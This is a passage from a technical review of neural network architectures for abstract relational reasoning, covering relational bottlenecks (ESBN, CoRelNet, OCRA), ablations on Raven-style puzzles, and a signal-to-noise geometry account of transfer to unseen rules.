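3. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Each stored vector has a tag beside it, and ESBN retrieves the weighted average of the tags. It also computes a confidence value between 0 and 1 from the scores themselves.
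4. ESBN stores z with a new tag from its controller, a recurrent network that carries a summary of earlier steps forward.
5. At the next step, the controller receives the retrieved tag and the confidence value, but not z.

Suppose the images are dog, cat, dog. The third image matches the first, so the controller receives the tag it wrote for the first image, with high confidence. If the images are plane, car, plane, it receives the same tag.

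The confidence value matters when memory holds a single entry, because the softmax then gives that entry a weight of 1 however poor the match is. Without the confidence value, a controller judging whether two images are the same would receive the same tag whether or not they matched. When Webb and colleagues removed the confidence values, ESBN's accuracy on this task fell to chance.

The ESBN experiments used four tasks with 100 Unicode characters. In the hardest version that all four tasks share, the training puzzles contain five characters and the test puzzles contain the other 95. Each character appears in a separate image, so the network does not have to find the objects. The table gives average percent accuracy over ten training runs. Chance is 50 percent on the first two tasks and 25 percent on the others.

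| Network | Same or different | Match the relation between two pairs | Complete a set of three | Copy a row's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| ESBN, no confidence values | 49.8 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| ESBN, no feature rescaling | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 95.2 |
| ESBN, untrained encoder | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
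| Transformer, untrained encoder | 100.0 | 46.8 | 26.9 | 27.5 |

The transformer was weak only when training contained few characters. When training included all 100 characters, it scored 88.7 percent on sets of three and 98.3 percent on row patterns, and ESBN's lead was small.

ESBN could not learn the same-or-different task without the feature rescaling that STSN also uses, even when every character appeared in training. Rescaling therefore helps learning as well as transfer.

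ESBN's advantage came from keeping the images' contents away from its controller, which makes it a more restricted network than the Neural Turing Machine. The Neural Turing Machine also has an external memory, but its controller receives the image vectors directly. It scored 34.0 percent on sets of three, so an external memory alone was not enough.

### From ESBN to CoRelNet

In *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, Kerg and colleagues asked which parts of ESBN it needed. CoRelNet drops the memory, the tags and the controller. It computes a similarity for every pair of objects i and j:

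R(i, j) = exp(zᵢ·zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ·zₖ), summed over all objects k

The decoder, a small network, receives this table's entries as one list. Webb and colleagues point out in their review of relational bottlenecks that ESBN's memory lookup amounts to computing one row of such a table at a time.

For the sequence dog, cat, dog, which has the pattern ABA, an encoder might give dog the vector (2, 0) and cat the vector (0, 2). The dot product of each vector with itself is 4, and the dot product of the two is 0. The first row of scores, which compares the first dog with each item in the sequence, is therefore 4, 0, 4. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 1 and 54.6, and dividing each by their sum, 110.2, gives 0.50, 0.01 and 0.50.

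| | Dog | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If the plane's vector is (0, −2) and the car's is (−2, 0), the sequence plane, car, plane gives exactly the same nine numbers. The sequence dog, cat, cat (ABB) gives a different table, whose first row is 0.96, 0.02, 0.02, and three dogs (AAA) give 0.33 everywhere. With a real encoder, the vectors of unfamiliar objects differ in length and are not exactly perpendicular, so the tables match only roughly.

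Kerg and colleagues compared the networks on seven relational games, in which objects lie on a 3 by 3 grid. They trained the networks on pentominoes (shapes made of five squares) and tested them on hexominoes (six squares). The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

| Task | CoRelNet | ESBN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the two objects the same? | 94.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 |
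| Do the outer two of three objects in a line match? | 96.6 | 79.5 | 90.9 |
| Does the top object recur in the bottom row? | 96.2 | 74.3 | 95.9 |
| Does it recur there beside two differing objects? | 92.2 | 63.0 | 75.1 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| Do two objects share colour, shape, both or neither? | 47.2 | 31.2 | 89.1 |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2 | 49.9 | 96.0 |

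CoRelNet beat ESBN on all seven, by 16 to 49 points. Both networks restrict the decoder to similarities, so this is good evidence for "weaker" bias in the sense of fewer specialised parts. Webb and colleagues suggest in their review that ESBN is harder to train because the training signal fades as it passes back through the recurrent steps, whereas CoRelNet processes all the similarities at once. However, CoRelNet's decoder expects a fixed number of objects, while ESBN can process a sequence of any length.

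The decoder's design mattered much less than its input. Replacing the decoder with a transformer that reads the rows of the table changed accuracy by less than 5 points on every task.

The comparison with the ordinary transformer concerns the other sense of "weaker", a looser restriction on what a network can learn. The transformer did about as well as CoRelNet on three of the tasks, which need only simple comparisons. It fell far behind on matching rows, which requires comparing one set of relations with another, and scored 50.3 percent. However, a network that had not learned the task at all would score about the same, and training lasted only 2,500 steps. In the experiments with Unicode characters, ESBN learned within 200 steps, while other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands. The transformer's score may therefore reflect slow learning rather than a failure to transfer.

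CoRelNet's 47.2 percent on colour and shape is about what a network would score by judging one attribute correctly and guessing the other, provided the four answers were equally common. A single similarity score per pair could be enough for the task. An encoder could count a shared colour as 2 and a shared shape as 1, and the totals 3, 2, 1 and 0 would distinguish the four cases. CoRelNet did not learn a code like this that worked on hexominoes.

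More recent designs remove this weakness without passing on the objects' contents. The Abstractor, the Slot Abstractor's reasoning module, has several attention heads, each of which can compare objects in a different respect. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) also found that a relational bottleneck can lead a network to separate the feature dimensions its task requires. The failure on colour and shape is therefore stronger evidence against using one score per pair than against bottlenecks in general.

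CoRelNet's success at finding the darker object is surprising, because the dot product of two objects is the same in either order. The explanation may be the diagonal of its similarity table, which contains each object's similarity to itself. Webb and colleagues define a purely relational signal as one made only of relations between different objects, so these entries don't qualify. Before the softmax, each diagonal entry is the dot product of an object's vector with itself, which depends on that object alone and could carry its brightness. The softmax then scales this value against the object's similarities to the others, but the two objects' entries could still differ in a way that shows which is darker. If so, a small amount of non-relational information passing through the bottleneck helped CoRelNet here.

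### Letting the objects' contents through

Kerg and colleagues loosened the restriction directly by giving the decoder the encoded images as well as the similarities. The new decoder could still compute everything the old one could, by giving the extra inputs zero weight. Yet the average accuracy of ESBN and the two versions of CoRelNet on unfamiliar characters fell, though only a little on completing sets of three. With so few characters in training, a decoder can fit the answers by memorising the characters, and training does not penalise this.

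*Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (Webb, Mondal and Cohen, 2023) reports more detailed ablations on images with several objects. Its network, OCRA, finds the objects with slot attention and separates each object's appearance from its position. It takes the dot product of each pair of appearances, adds the positions of the two objects, and passes the results to a transformer. The transformer can use the positions to match each relation to its objects, which CoRelNet cannot do when slots arrive in random order. The table gives average percent accuracy over ten runs, again after training on five characters.

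| Change to OCRA | Match the relation between two pairs | Copy a row's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| Pass the slots straight to the transformer | 74.8 | 81.2 |
| Replace the dot product with a flexible network for pairs | 63.6 | 76.6 |
| Replace it with a learned linear layer that outputs one number | 50.7 | 48.1 |
| Stop separating position from appearance | 50.3 | 75.4 |
| Treat 16 patches of the image as the objects | 56.6 | 84.4 |

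The network did best when it compared inputs with a dot product, which restricts what it can learn. It did worse with no comparison part, and worst with a flexible one that doesn't impose such a restriction. The result therefore supports removing a part only if that part is unsuitable.

The linear layer did worst, though it lets through just as little as the dot product. Its failure has a simple mathematical cause. The layer scores a pair of objects a and b as s(a, b) = u·a + v·b, plus a constant, and therefore

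s(a, a) + s(b, b) = s(a, b) + s(b, a)

The layer that replaced the dot product can't score all matching pairs higher than mismatched ones, so the transformer would have to combine several scores to work out whether two objects are the same. This ablation is therefore weaker evidence for the dot product than the size of the drop suggests.

Mondal and colleagues replaced the Slot Abstractor's relational attention with ordinary attention, which passes on what the objects look like. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 43.9 percent on sets of three, from 96.4 to 60.0 percent on row patterns, and from 91.6 to 58.2 percent on matching pairs. The swap also changed which vectors decide where attention goes, so the bottleneck may not account for the whole drop. Still, the results for OCRA, the Slot Abstractor and Kerg and colleagues' networks all suggest that when training contains few objects, letting a network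 use their appearance makes the rules it learns transfer worse.

*Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023) proves that the Abstractor module can approximate any relation function, so the bottleneck limits the information passed on from a comparison without limiting which comparisons the network can make.

### A looser similarity score

CoRelNet's dot product is symmetric, so comparing a with b gives the same score as comparing b with a. Kerg and colleagues replaced it with a learnable score:

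s(a, b) = (W₁a)·(W₂b)

If training makes W₁ and W₂ equal to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the score becomes the ordinary dot product. The looser version could therefore have matched the original, but it did worse on unfamiliar characters. Kerg and colleagues conclude that the symmetric score has to be built in.

The ordinary dot product makes a promise about objects that training never included. For any vectors a and b, the squared distance between them cannot be negative:

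a·a + b·b − 2(a·b) ≥ 0

It follows that a·b is at most the average of a·a and b·b. If all vectors have the same length, identical objects always score higher than different ones. Kerg and colleagues claim this without the condition on length, but (1, 0) scores 1 with itself and 3 with (3, 0). Rescaling the features probably makes such cases less common.

The learnable score does not guarantee this. For example, if W₁ leaves two-dimensional vectors unchanged and W₂ rotates them by 90 degrees, every object has a similarity of 0 to itself. Training can rule this out only for the objects in the training set. Five characters form 25 ordered pairs, while the product of W₁ and W₂ has 16,384 entries for the 128-dimensional vectors in these experiments, so many settings fit the training pairs but give different scores to new ones.

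Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that, for a large family of tasks, transformers trained on enough examples learn abstract relations and apply them to new symbols, while classical fully connected networks fail to do so. Adding just two trainable parameters to each attention head improved the transformers' data efficiency. These results suggest that loosening the comparison raises the number of examples needed but does not make transfer impossible.

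Symmetry also has a drawback in matrix puzzles. A symmetric score gives shades 2 and 4 the same similarity as shades 4 and 2, so it cannot by itself distinguish a rising progression from a falling one. The Abstractor avoids this by using separate matrices for the two objects in a pair, as in the learnable score. In the Slot Abstractor, Mondal and colleagues gave the two matrices the same starting values and let them diverge during training. This is a soft preference for symmetry, and the network transferred well after training on five characters. They did not report a version with different starting values, so the benefit of the shared start is unknown.

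In the ESBN paper, Webb and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck's strict division between images and tags is necessary. They propose a similar compromise, encouraging the division with a penalty during training instead of enforcing it. This would test Wilson's case for soft preferences more directly than simply removing the division.

### Distracting colours

The untrained encoders in the ESBN experiments kept their random initial weights. Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet also transferred its rules with such an encoder, which left all the learning to the decoder. A random encoder is enough if it gives different images different vectors, because identical images already get identical ones.

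They then gave each character a background colour irrelevant to the answer. Networks with random, untrained encoders did poorly because these encoders give different vectors for the same character on red and on blue, so the similarity table no longer records a match. Networks with trained encoders did better, but colour still interfered with their performance on unfamiliar characters. They often needed a strong penalty on the size of the encoded values, which pushes many of those values to zero.

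The difficulty came from the encoder. Another version of the same-or-different task showed characters and colours in separate images, in the order character, colour, character, colour. Colour therefore always occupied the same positions in the similarity table, and the decoder could learn to ignore those positions. CoRelNet stayed close to perfect even when training contained only two of the 100 characters, while ESBN and the transformer got worse as the number of training characters fell.

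A relational bottleneck therefore doesn't determine which features a network should compare. The network's encoder has to learn that from data or get it from another assumption, such as the penalty. In PGM, a network cannot simply learn to ignore an attribute such as the shade of the shapes, because it may be a distraction in one puzzle and the subject of the rule in the next.

### Patterns that training left out

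Kerg and colleagues also withheld some of the patterns from training, along with most of the characters. In one task, the network compared groups of three characters, training on the patterns AAA, ABA and BAA and testing on ABC and AAB. In another, it completed a row of four to match the pattern of the row above. Training rows contained at most two different characters, and test rows contained exactly three. CoRelNet solved both tasks almost perfectly, and it outperformed ESBN and the transformer on all the tasks with withheld patterns.

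Every network became less accurate on rows of four when Kerg and colleagues also removed the patterns ABAA and ABAB from training. Removing only one of the two did not lower CoRelNet's accuracy. The researchers suggest that, with both removed, the training set no longer contained some of the basic elements from which the network could build all the other patterns.

The patterns suggest that those elements might include a second character that differs from both its neighbours. Among patterns of four with at most two different characters, only ABAA and ABAB have this feature. In AABA the second character matches the first, and in ABBA it matches the third. Judging by the patterns that Kerg and colleagues list for a version with the training and test sets swapped, the test rows were ABCA, ABCB and ABCC, which all have the feature. Training on either withheld pattern would have shown the network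 an example of it, but with both withheld it saw none.

In this experiment, restricting CoRelNet to similarities let it handle new patterns as long as training covered the combinations of matches and mismatches that make them up. Removing specialised parts from ESBN also helped with this, but neither change made up for combinations missing from training.

### Removing parts of STSN

Mondal and colleagues ran ablations of a general-purpose assumption in STSN, which combines slot attention with an ordinary transformer. They used I-RAVEN, where the test puzzles follow rules seen in training.

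| Change to STSN | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.7 |
| No dropout | 93.4 |
| No dropout, no image augmentation | 90.3 |
| No dropout, four transformer layers instead of six | 88.6 |
| No dropout, no rescaling of features | 86.5 |
| No dropout, no slot attention | 71.0 |

Every change below the second row started from the network without dropout, so removing slot attention lowered accuracy from 93.4 to 71.0 percent, a drop of 22.4 points. The drop was largest in crowded panels. Accuracy fell from 97.8 to 90.0 percent on puzzles with one centred shape, and from 89.6 to 53.0 percent on those with a small grid of shapes inside a large shape.

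Part of that drop may come from the smaller representation rather than the loss of object slots. Without slot attention, STSN averaged the image features over the whole panel, so the transformer received one vector of 32 numbers per panel instead of nine, and 32 numbers may be too few to describe a crowded panel.

Another ablation avoids this problem by keeping all nine slots and changing only the weight of the reconstruction error in STSN's training loss, which is normally 1,000. With a weight of 100, slots tended to combine several objects and accuracy was 90.1 percent. With a weight of 1, the reconstructed panels no longer resembled the originals and accuracy was 74.2 percent, almost as low as without slot attention.

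The low-weight network had the same architecture as the full one and could in principle have learned the same solution. But its preference for separating objects was too weak, and training on 42,000 puzzles did not strengthen it enough. This result is evidence against weaker inductive bias when that means a weaker preference, and it supports Wilson's view that flexible networks need such preferences.

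Once the objects were separated, reducing the general-purpose transformer from six layers to four lowered the score by 4.8 points, which gives some support to the case for flexibility. But Mondal and colleagues ran none of these ablations on PGM's held-out splits, so the results show what STSN needs to learn familiar rules from limited data and leave open whether separating objects helps it apply a relation to an attribute when it hasn't seen the two together in training.

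## Tests on wholly unseen rules, with people as a reference

Shang and colleagues designed a simpler task, SimplifiedRPM, to find out how well networks transfer to unfamiliar rules. Every test question depends on rules missing from the training set. They tested four networks on the task and gave people some of the questions. They also used a geometric theory from object recognition research to work out why the networks could tell some unfamiliar rules apart but not others.

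### How SimplifiedRPM works

A SimplifiedRPM question has three rows of three panels. The top row follows a rule, and the solver has to decide which of the two rows below it follows the same rule. If the objects in the top row all share a shape while their number varies, the right choice is the lower row whose objects also share a shape, even if it is a different shape.

Each of the ten relations can apply to four attributes, which makes 40 rules. The attributes are shape, size, shade, and a combined attribute for number and position. Shang and colleagues combined number and position because a row with constant positions automatically has a constant number of objects.

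| Type | Relations | Example row |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Constant, up by 1, up by 2, down by 1, down by 2 | 2, 4, 6 objects |
| Arithmetic | Addition, subtraction | 2, 3, 5 objects |
| Logical | AND, OR, XOR | Triangle; triangle and square; square |

Every row follows exactly one rule. The generator varies the other attributes at random and redraws them if they happen to form a second rule. The experiment then has four steps:

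1. Shang and colleagues withhold five of the 40 rules at random, taking no relation more than once.
2. They train a network on 10,000 rows for each of the other 35 rules. The network sees one row at a time and has to name its rule.
3. They discard the layer that names the rule and keep the vector that feeds into it, which serves as the network's representation of the row.
4. They build questions from the five withheld rules. The network's answer is the row whose vector lies closer, in a straight line, to the vector of the top row.

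The wrong row also follows a withheld rule, so the network cannot eliminate it by recognising something from training. The five withheld rules form 20 ordered pairs, with 500 questions for each. Shang and colleagues repeated the procedure for 15 random choices of the five rules. Guessing gives an error rate of 50 percent and comparing the rows' raw pixels gives 47.5 percent, so pixel similarity alone barely helps to identify the correct row.

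"Unseen" here means that the combination of relation and attribute is new. Each relation still appears in training with at least three attributes, and each attribute with at least five relations. A learner with one shared part per relation and one per attribute would therefore have training data for every part. The labels do not help it find those parts, though, because each of the 35 rules has its own label, and the labels don't show that adding sizes and adding shades involve the same relation. PGM's optional labels mark the relation and the attribute separately.

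### Why not RAVEN or PGM

Shang and colleagues built a new dataset because RAVEN withholds no rules from training and PGM's held-out-triple puzzles can mix withheld rules with familiar ones.

A rough calculation suggests that about 45 percent of the test puzzles in the PGM split that withholds seven triples include a familiar rule. I assume that 63 percent of PGM puzzles have one rule and 37 percent have two, which fits the average of 1.37, that the generator draws triples at random, and that the test set consists of the puzzles with at least one withheld triple. Two-rule puzzles would then make up about half of the test set, because each has two chances to contain a withheld triple. A network that could use only the familiar rule would still eliminate some wrong answers, so scores of 20 to 27 percent on this split may reflect even less transfer than they seem to.

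SimplifiedRPM avoids this problem but is less like Raven's test. It has one rule per row, one example of the rule instead of two, and two choices instead of eight. A solver doesn't have to find several rules at once or work out what the missing panel should contain.

### The order of the four networks

SCL, which applies the same relation filters to every feature, had the lowest error on unseen rules, followed by a Vision Transformer, WReN and ResNet-50. All four did better than guessing. Judging by the significance levels Shang and colleagues report, the transformer beat WReN in all 15 splits and SCL beat the transformer in at least 14. They rank WReN ahead of ResNet-50 but describe both models' errors as similarly high.

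The models' ranking does not consistently rise or fall with the amount of relational structure built into them. The Vision Transformer cuts each panel into nine patches and has no component for comparing panels, yet it beat WReN, which compares them in pairs. ResNet-50, which also lacks such a component, came last, while SCL, which makes the strictest assumption about relations, came first.

A better explanation of the order is how well each model's assumption fits the task. WReN compares panels in pairs, which suits addition and XOR poorly because those rules involve three panels at once. SCL's assumption holds exactly in SimplifiedRPM, whose generator applies every relation to each attribute in the same way. The result is good evidence that a correct assumption helps, but the dataset contains no rules that violate SCL's assumption.

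Shang and colleagues point out that SCL also outperforms these networks on PGM's held-out triples. But in the scores that Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected, WReN did slightly better on those puzzles than a vision transformer, whereas the vision transformer did better on SimplifiedRPM. The vision transformer's advantage on SimplifiedRPM may therefore depend on the task or on how each group trained its networks.

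The models rank in the same order on unseen rules as on familiar ones. SCL made the fewest errors when naming the rules of new rows built from the 35 training rules, followed by the transformer, WReN and ResNet-50. Some of SCL's lead in transfer may therefore come from learning the training rules better.

All four networks identified familiar arithmetic rules much more accurately than familiar logical ones, but arithmetic was the hardest type of unseen rule for ResNet-50, WReN and the transformer. These networks had learned to add sizes, for instance, but not in a way that carried over to shades. SCL was about equally inaccurate on unseen arithmetic and logical rules and much better on unseen progressions. Progressions may be easier for every network because a withheld progression has up to four close relatives in training, on the same attribute but with a different step, while a withheld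 addition has only one, subtraction.

Four architectures are too few to measure the effect of the strength of bias. Even if transfer had followed strength perfectly, that order would arise by chance one time in 24. The networks also differ in size, depth and training time, from 60 passes through the data for WReN to 200 for the transformer. Shang and colleagues trained all of them with stochastic gradient descent, which is more usual for convolutional networks than for transformers. Jahrens and Martinetz found that training changes alone can move a WReN-like network by more than 30 points on PGM. A direct test would gradually loosen the sharing in SCL, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and use the same 15 splits. For example, it could give each feature its own relation filters and penalise differences between them.

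### Removing a relation altogether

Withholding a combination from training is a milder test than withholding a relation. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Binze Li (2025) removed every I-RAVEN training puzzle in which any attribute followed a progression. In a harder version, Li also removed every puzzle with arithmetic. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the seven layouts. Guessing would give 12.5%.

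| Network | Progression removed, familiar rules | Progression removed, missing rule | Both removed, familiar rules | Both removed, missing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer reading text | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| Dual-Contrast Network | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |
| CoPINet | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |

The transformer did best, but Li gave it a text description of each shape's type, size, shade and angle, while the other two networks had to read these from images. We therefore can't tell how much of its lead came from looser assumptions and how much from easier input. The transformer also had to write out the missing panel. On puzzles with one centred shape, it got 96.9 percent of the symbols right but only 45.3 percent of the answers, because candidates often differ by one or two symbols.

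Its 47 percent on missing progressions is less impressive than it looks, because a model can score 50 percent by finding only two of the three rules that separate I-RAVEN's candidates.

Sharing a relation across attributes, as SCL does, cannot help here, because the shared part never trains on a progression. A stronger assumption could help, such as the earlier one that the third value in a row is a weighted sum of the first two, with the weights solved for in each puzzle. From the rows (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4), such a learner gets the weights −1 and 2, and it then completes a row that begins 4, 5 with 6. It can therefore solve a progression even if it trained only on addition, for which both weights are 1. It would fail on XOR, which is not a weighted sum. Li calls for stronger inductive biases for relational reasoning, but the experiment included no network with such an assumption.

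### The same questions for people

A network's error rate on unseen rules means little unless we know how hard the questions are. Shang and colleagues recruited 25 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each answered 60 questions from a pool of 130, made up of ten questions for each of 13 pairs of rules. They first worked through three practice questions on other rules, with explanations. They then had unlimited time, received no feedback and earned more for accurate answers.

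They chose the wrong row 27.0 percent of the time. For comparison, Shang and colleagues trained ten SCL networks for each pair, with both of its rules withheld, and tested them on the same questions. SCL's average error was 26.8 percent.

The table shows six of the 13 pairs.

| Rule of the top row and the right choice | Rule of the wrong choice | Human error (%) | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
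| Number falls by 1 | AND on shape | 11 | 10.3 |
| Number rises by 1 | Constant number | 14 | 7.2 |
| XOR on shape | AND on position | 20 | 18.6 |
| AND on shape | XOR on shape | 47 | 17.8 |
| OR on position | XOR on position | 48 | 20.6 |
| XOR on position | Subtraction on number | 51 | 14.7 |

Shang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of difficulty of the pairs for models and for people. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. SCL's errors had a correlation of 0.62 with people's errors and 0.90 with their response times, so people tended to take longer over the pairs on which SCL was less accurate. The errors of ResNet-50 and the transformer did not correlate significantly with people's. For WReN the correlation was −0.67, so it tended to do worse on the pairs that people solved more easily.

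These correlations are based on 13 pairs. People's error rates were 11 to 23 percent on nine of them and 43 to 51 percent, close to guessing, on the other four. All four had a logical rule to match. A correlation of 0.62 could come mostly from SCL also doing badly on those four. The link with response time might partly reflect crowded pictures, since panels with several different objects take longer to inspect.

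The coverage is narrow too, since all 13 pairs use rules on number, position or shape, and none involves size or shade. The pairs also seem harder than average for SCL, whose error over all 15 random splits was significantly below 22.7 percent.

Although the averages match, SCL trained on 350,000 labelled rows and the participants had three practice questions. However, Shang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have met rules such as "one more each time" long before the experiment, whereas the networks had not seen the withheld rules. They suggest testing people on relations that nobody is likely to have encountered.

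People and networks can also reach similar scores in different ways. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), both played a game of uncovering hidden red tiles on a 7 by 7 board. In one set of boards, a simple rule such as symmetry determined the pattern. To make a second set, Kumar and colleagues trained a network to guess a missing tile from the others and used its guesses to generate boards with almost the same local statistics but no underlying rule. People did better on the first set, while the networks that learned to play the game did slightly better on the second. This suggests the networks had learned statistical patterns that accompany the rules instead of the rules themselves.

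SimplifiedRPM has no such imitation rows. SCL therefore resembles people in the questions that are hard for it, but it remains open whether SCL and the participants solved the easy ones in the same way.

### Clusters of rows and the signal-to-noise formula

Shang and colleagues explain the networks' errors by the shape of their representations. A network represents each row as a vector, which can be treated as a point in space. The points for all the rows that follow one rule form a cloud, which they call a rule manifold. A network answers correctly when two points from the same cloud lie closer together than two points from different clouds.

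The mathematics comes from Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They wanted to know why a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object can tell apart kinds it has never seen, such as coatis and numbats, from one or a few pictures of each. An image network they tested was right 92.0 percent of the time with a single example of each new kind. A SimplifiedRPM question has the same form, where the two choices are the single examples and the top row is the item to classify.

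For rules a and b, let the top row follow rule a. The probability of an error is H(SNR), where H(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. H is 50 percent at 0, about 16 percent at 1 and about 2 percent at 2. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is approximately

SNR = ½ (S + B) / √(1/D + Oₐ + O_b)

The terms are as follows:

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds divided by Rₐ², the average squared distance of cloud a's points from their centre.
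- B, the bias, is R_b²/Rₐ² − 1. It is negative when cloud a is the larger one.
- D, the dimensionality, is the effective number of directions in which cloud a spreads out. If Rᵢ² is the variance in direction i, then D = (ΣRᵢ²)² / ΣRᵢ⁴. A cloud that spreads equally in ten directions and not at all in the others has D = 10.
- Oₐ and O_b, the overlaps, are S multiplied by the share of each cloud's variance that lies along the line between the two centres.

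This is Sorscher and colleagues' formula for one example of each kind. The version in Shang and colleagues' paper omits the factor of ½ and repeats the overlap of cloud a where the overlap of cloud b should be.

Higher dimensionality helps by making distances within a cloud more uniform. When points scatter along only one or two directions, some pairs from the same cloud lie very close together and others very far apart, so a single example can mislead. With scatter in many directions, these differences average out, and even a small gap between the clouds' centres shows up reliably.

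The following made-up cases, with clouds of equal size (B = 0), show how the terms interact.

| Case | S | D | Oₐ + O_b | SNR | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 15.9 |
| Signal doubles | 0.8 | 25 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.3 |
| Signal doubles, dimensionality collapses | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 21.2 |
| Signal doubles, a tenth of each cloud lies along the signal | 0.8 | 16 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 19.8 |

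In the first row, for example, half of 0.4 is 0.2 and the square root of 1/25 is also 0.2, so the ratio is 1. In the last two rows the centres are further apart than at the start, but the network makes more errors.

Bias makes the error depend on which rule the top row follows. If R_b² is 0.8 times Rₐ² in the starting case, B is −0.2 and the error rises to 31 percent when the top row follows rule a. When it follows rule b, S and B are measured relative to the smaller cloud, so S becomes 0.5, B becomes 0.25 and the error is only 3 percent. Sorscher and colleagues found this asymmetry in real images, where a network was 87 percent accurate on one flower when the alternative was a second flower, and 44 percent accurate with their roles reversed.

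The short formula leaves out some smaller terms. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) includes one for the overlap between the directions in which the two clouds spread. If both clouds in the third case spread equally along the same four directions, this term adds another ¼ under the square root, and the error rises from 21 to 29 percent.

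Shang and colleagues measured the clouds of the withheld rules in each network and used them to predict its errors. The predictions closely matched the actual errors in all four networks. The calculation requires rows that follow the withheld rules, so it explains a network's errors on those rules but can't forecast them from the training rules alone.

### What training did to the clouds

Training raised the ratio for unseen rules in every network. In ResNet-50, WReN and the transformer, the signal and dimensionality rose and the overlap fell, all of which help. In SCL, dimensionality fell and overlap grew, which hurt, but the signal rose so much more than in the other networks that SCL still did best.

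The networks also built up their representations at different layers. In ResNet-50 and the transformer, the ratio rose gradually from layer to layer. In WReN it stopped improving once the network had added up its pairwise comparisons, which suggests that the comparisons were the bottleneck. In SCL it improved most sharply in the ordinary layer just after the shared relation filters, possibly because the filters' output still contains information about every attribute, including those that vary at random, and the next layer has to separate out the relevant part.

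Shang and colleagues explain the link between higher signal and lower dimensionality as compression. The representations of the 35 training rules lie mostly in 35 directions, about what one would expect from a network trained to distinguish 35 rules. During training, the clouds of representations for the unseen rules move into those same directions. The network would then represent a withheld rule, such as addition of shades, as a mixture of rules it knows, perhaps part addition of sizes and part progression of shades. Two unseen rules are easy to distinguish if their mixtures differ, but each cloud has fewer directions to spread in.

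Shang and colleagues describe compression as a general mechanism across architectures, but the evidence for it is strong only in SCL. Over training, the rank correlation between signal and dimensionality was −0.77 in SCL, about −0.4 in WReN and the transformer, and −0.12 in ResNet-50. The correlation between signal and the share of an unseen rule's variance that falls in the 35 training directions was 0.90 in SCL and 0.01 in ResNet-50.

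Studies of object recognition independently support the trade-off, though not its explanation. Sorscher and colleagues had already noticed that signal rises and dimensionality drops in the last layers of image networks. St-Yves and colleagues applied the same theory to brain scans of eight people who each saw at least 9,000 photographs. They found a strong negative correlation between signal and dimensionality, both across regions of the visual cortex and across network layers. Most of their analysis used predictions from a model of the scans, which are less noisy than the scans themselves.

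The training objective could also explain the compression. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, explain that low-dimensional clouds let a simple classifier separate a larger number of familiar categories, whereas high-dimensional clouds are better for learning a new category from a few examples. Training on familiar rules can therefore favour a geometry that is worse for unfamiliar rules. This can happen even in a transformer that starts out with few assumptions about relations, because training can confine its representations to the directions needed for the familiar rules.

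Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found signs of this drawback in image classifiers. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on their training categories differed widely on new ones, and those whose representations of the training categories had lower effective dimensionality tended to do worse. They then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 architectures. The second set was more accurate on familiar categories, but the first transferred better in architectures where it had a higher dimensionality and a higher score on a related geometric measure.

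SCL lost dimensionality and still transferred best, but this may not contradict the finding, because the comparisons differ. Chou and colleagues measured the clouds of familiar categories, defined dimensionality differently, and held the architecture fixed in their test on published weights. SCL's lead came from comparing different architectures, so a version of SCL that lost less dimensionality might transfer better still.

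### Training for the geometry directly

Shang and colleagues tried to produce such a version with a new training objective, which they call SNRloss. Instead of training the network to name rules, it rewards a high signal-to-noise ratio between them:

loss = Σ exp(−SNRₐ), summed over ordered pairs of rules (a, b)

Each training batch contained 16 rows for each of 32 training rules. This objective favours one kind of solution without changing the architecture, so it is a soft bias in Wilson's sense.

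As intended, SNRloss gave SCL's unseen rules higher dimensionality and less overlap than ordinary training did, while keeping the signal fairly strong. But its error on unseen rules, 16.2 percent, did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training. Prototypical loss, which pulls each row towards the average of other rows with the same rule, also produced high dimensionality, but it had the weakest signal and the highest error, at 22.7 percent.

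This is probably because SNRloss, like ordinary training, applies only to the training rules. On new rows from those rules, SCL reached an average ratio of 9.66, at which the predicted error is practically zero. By comparison, an error of 16.2 percent corresponds to a ratio of about 1. At 9.66, a pair of rules adds about 0.00006 to the loss, so further training can barely reduce it. The unseen rules, where the ratio is low, don't contribute to the loss.

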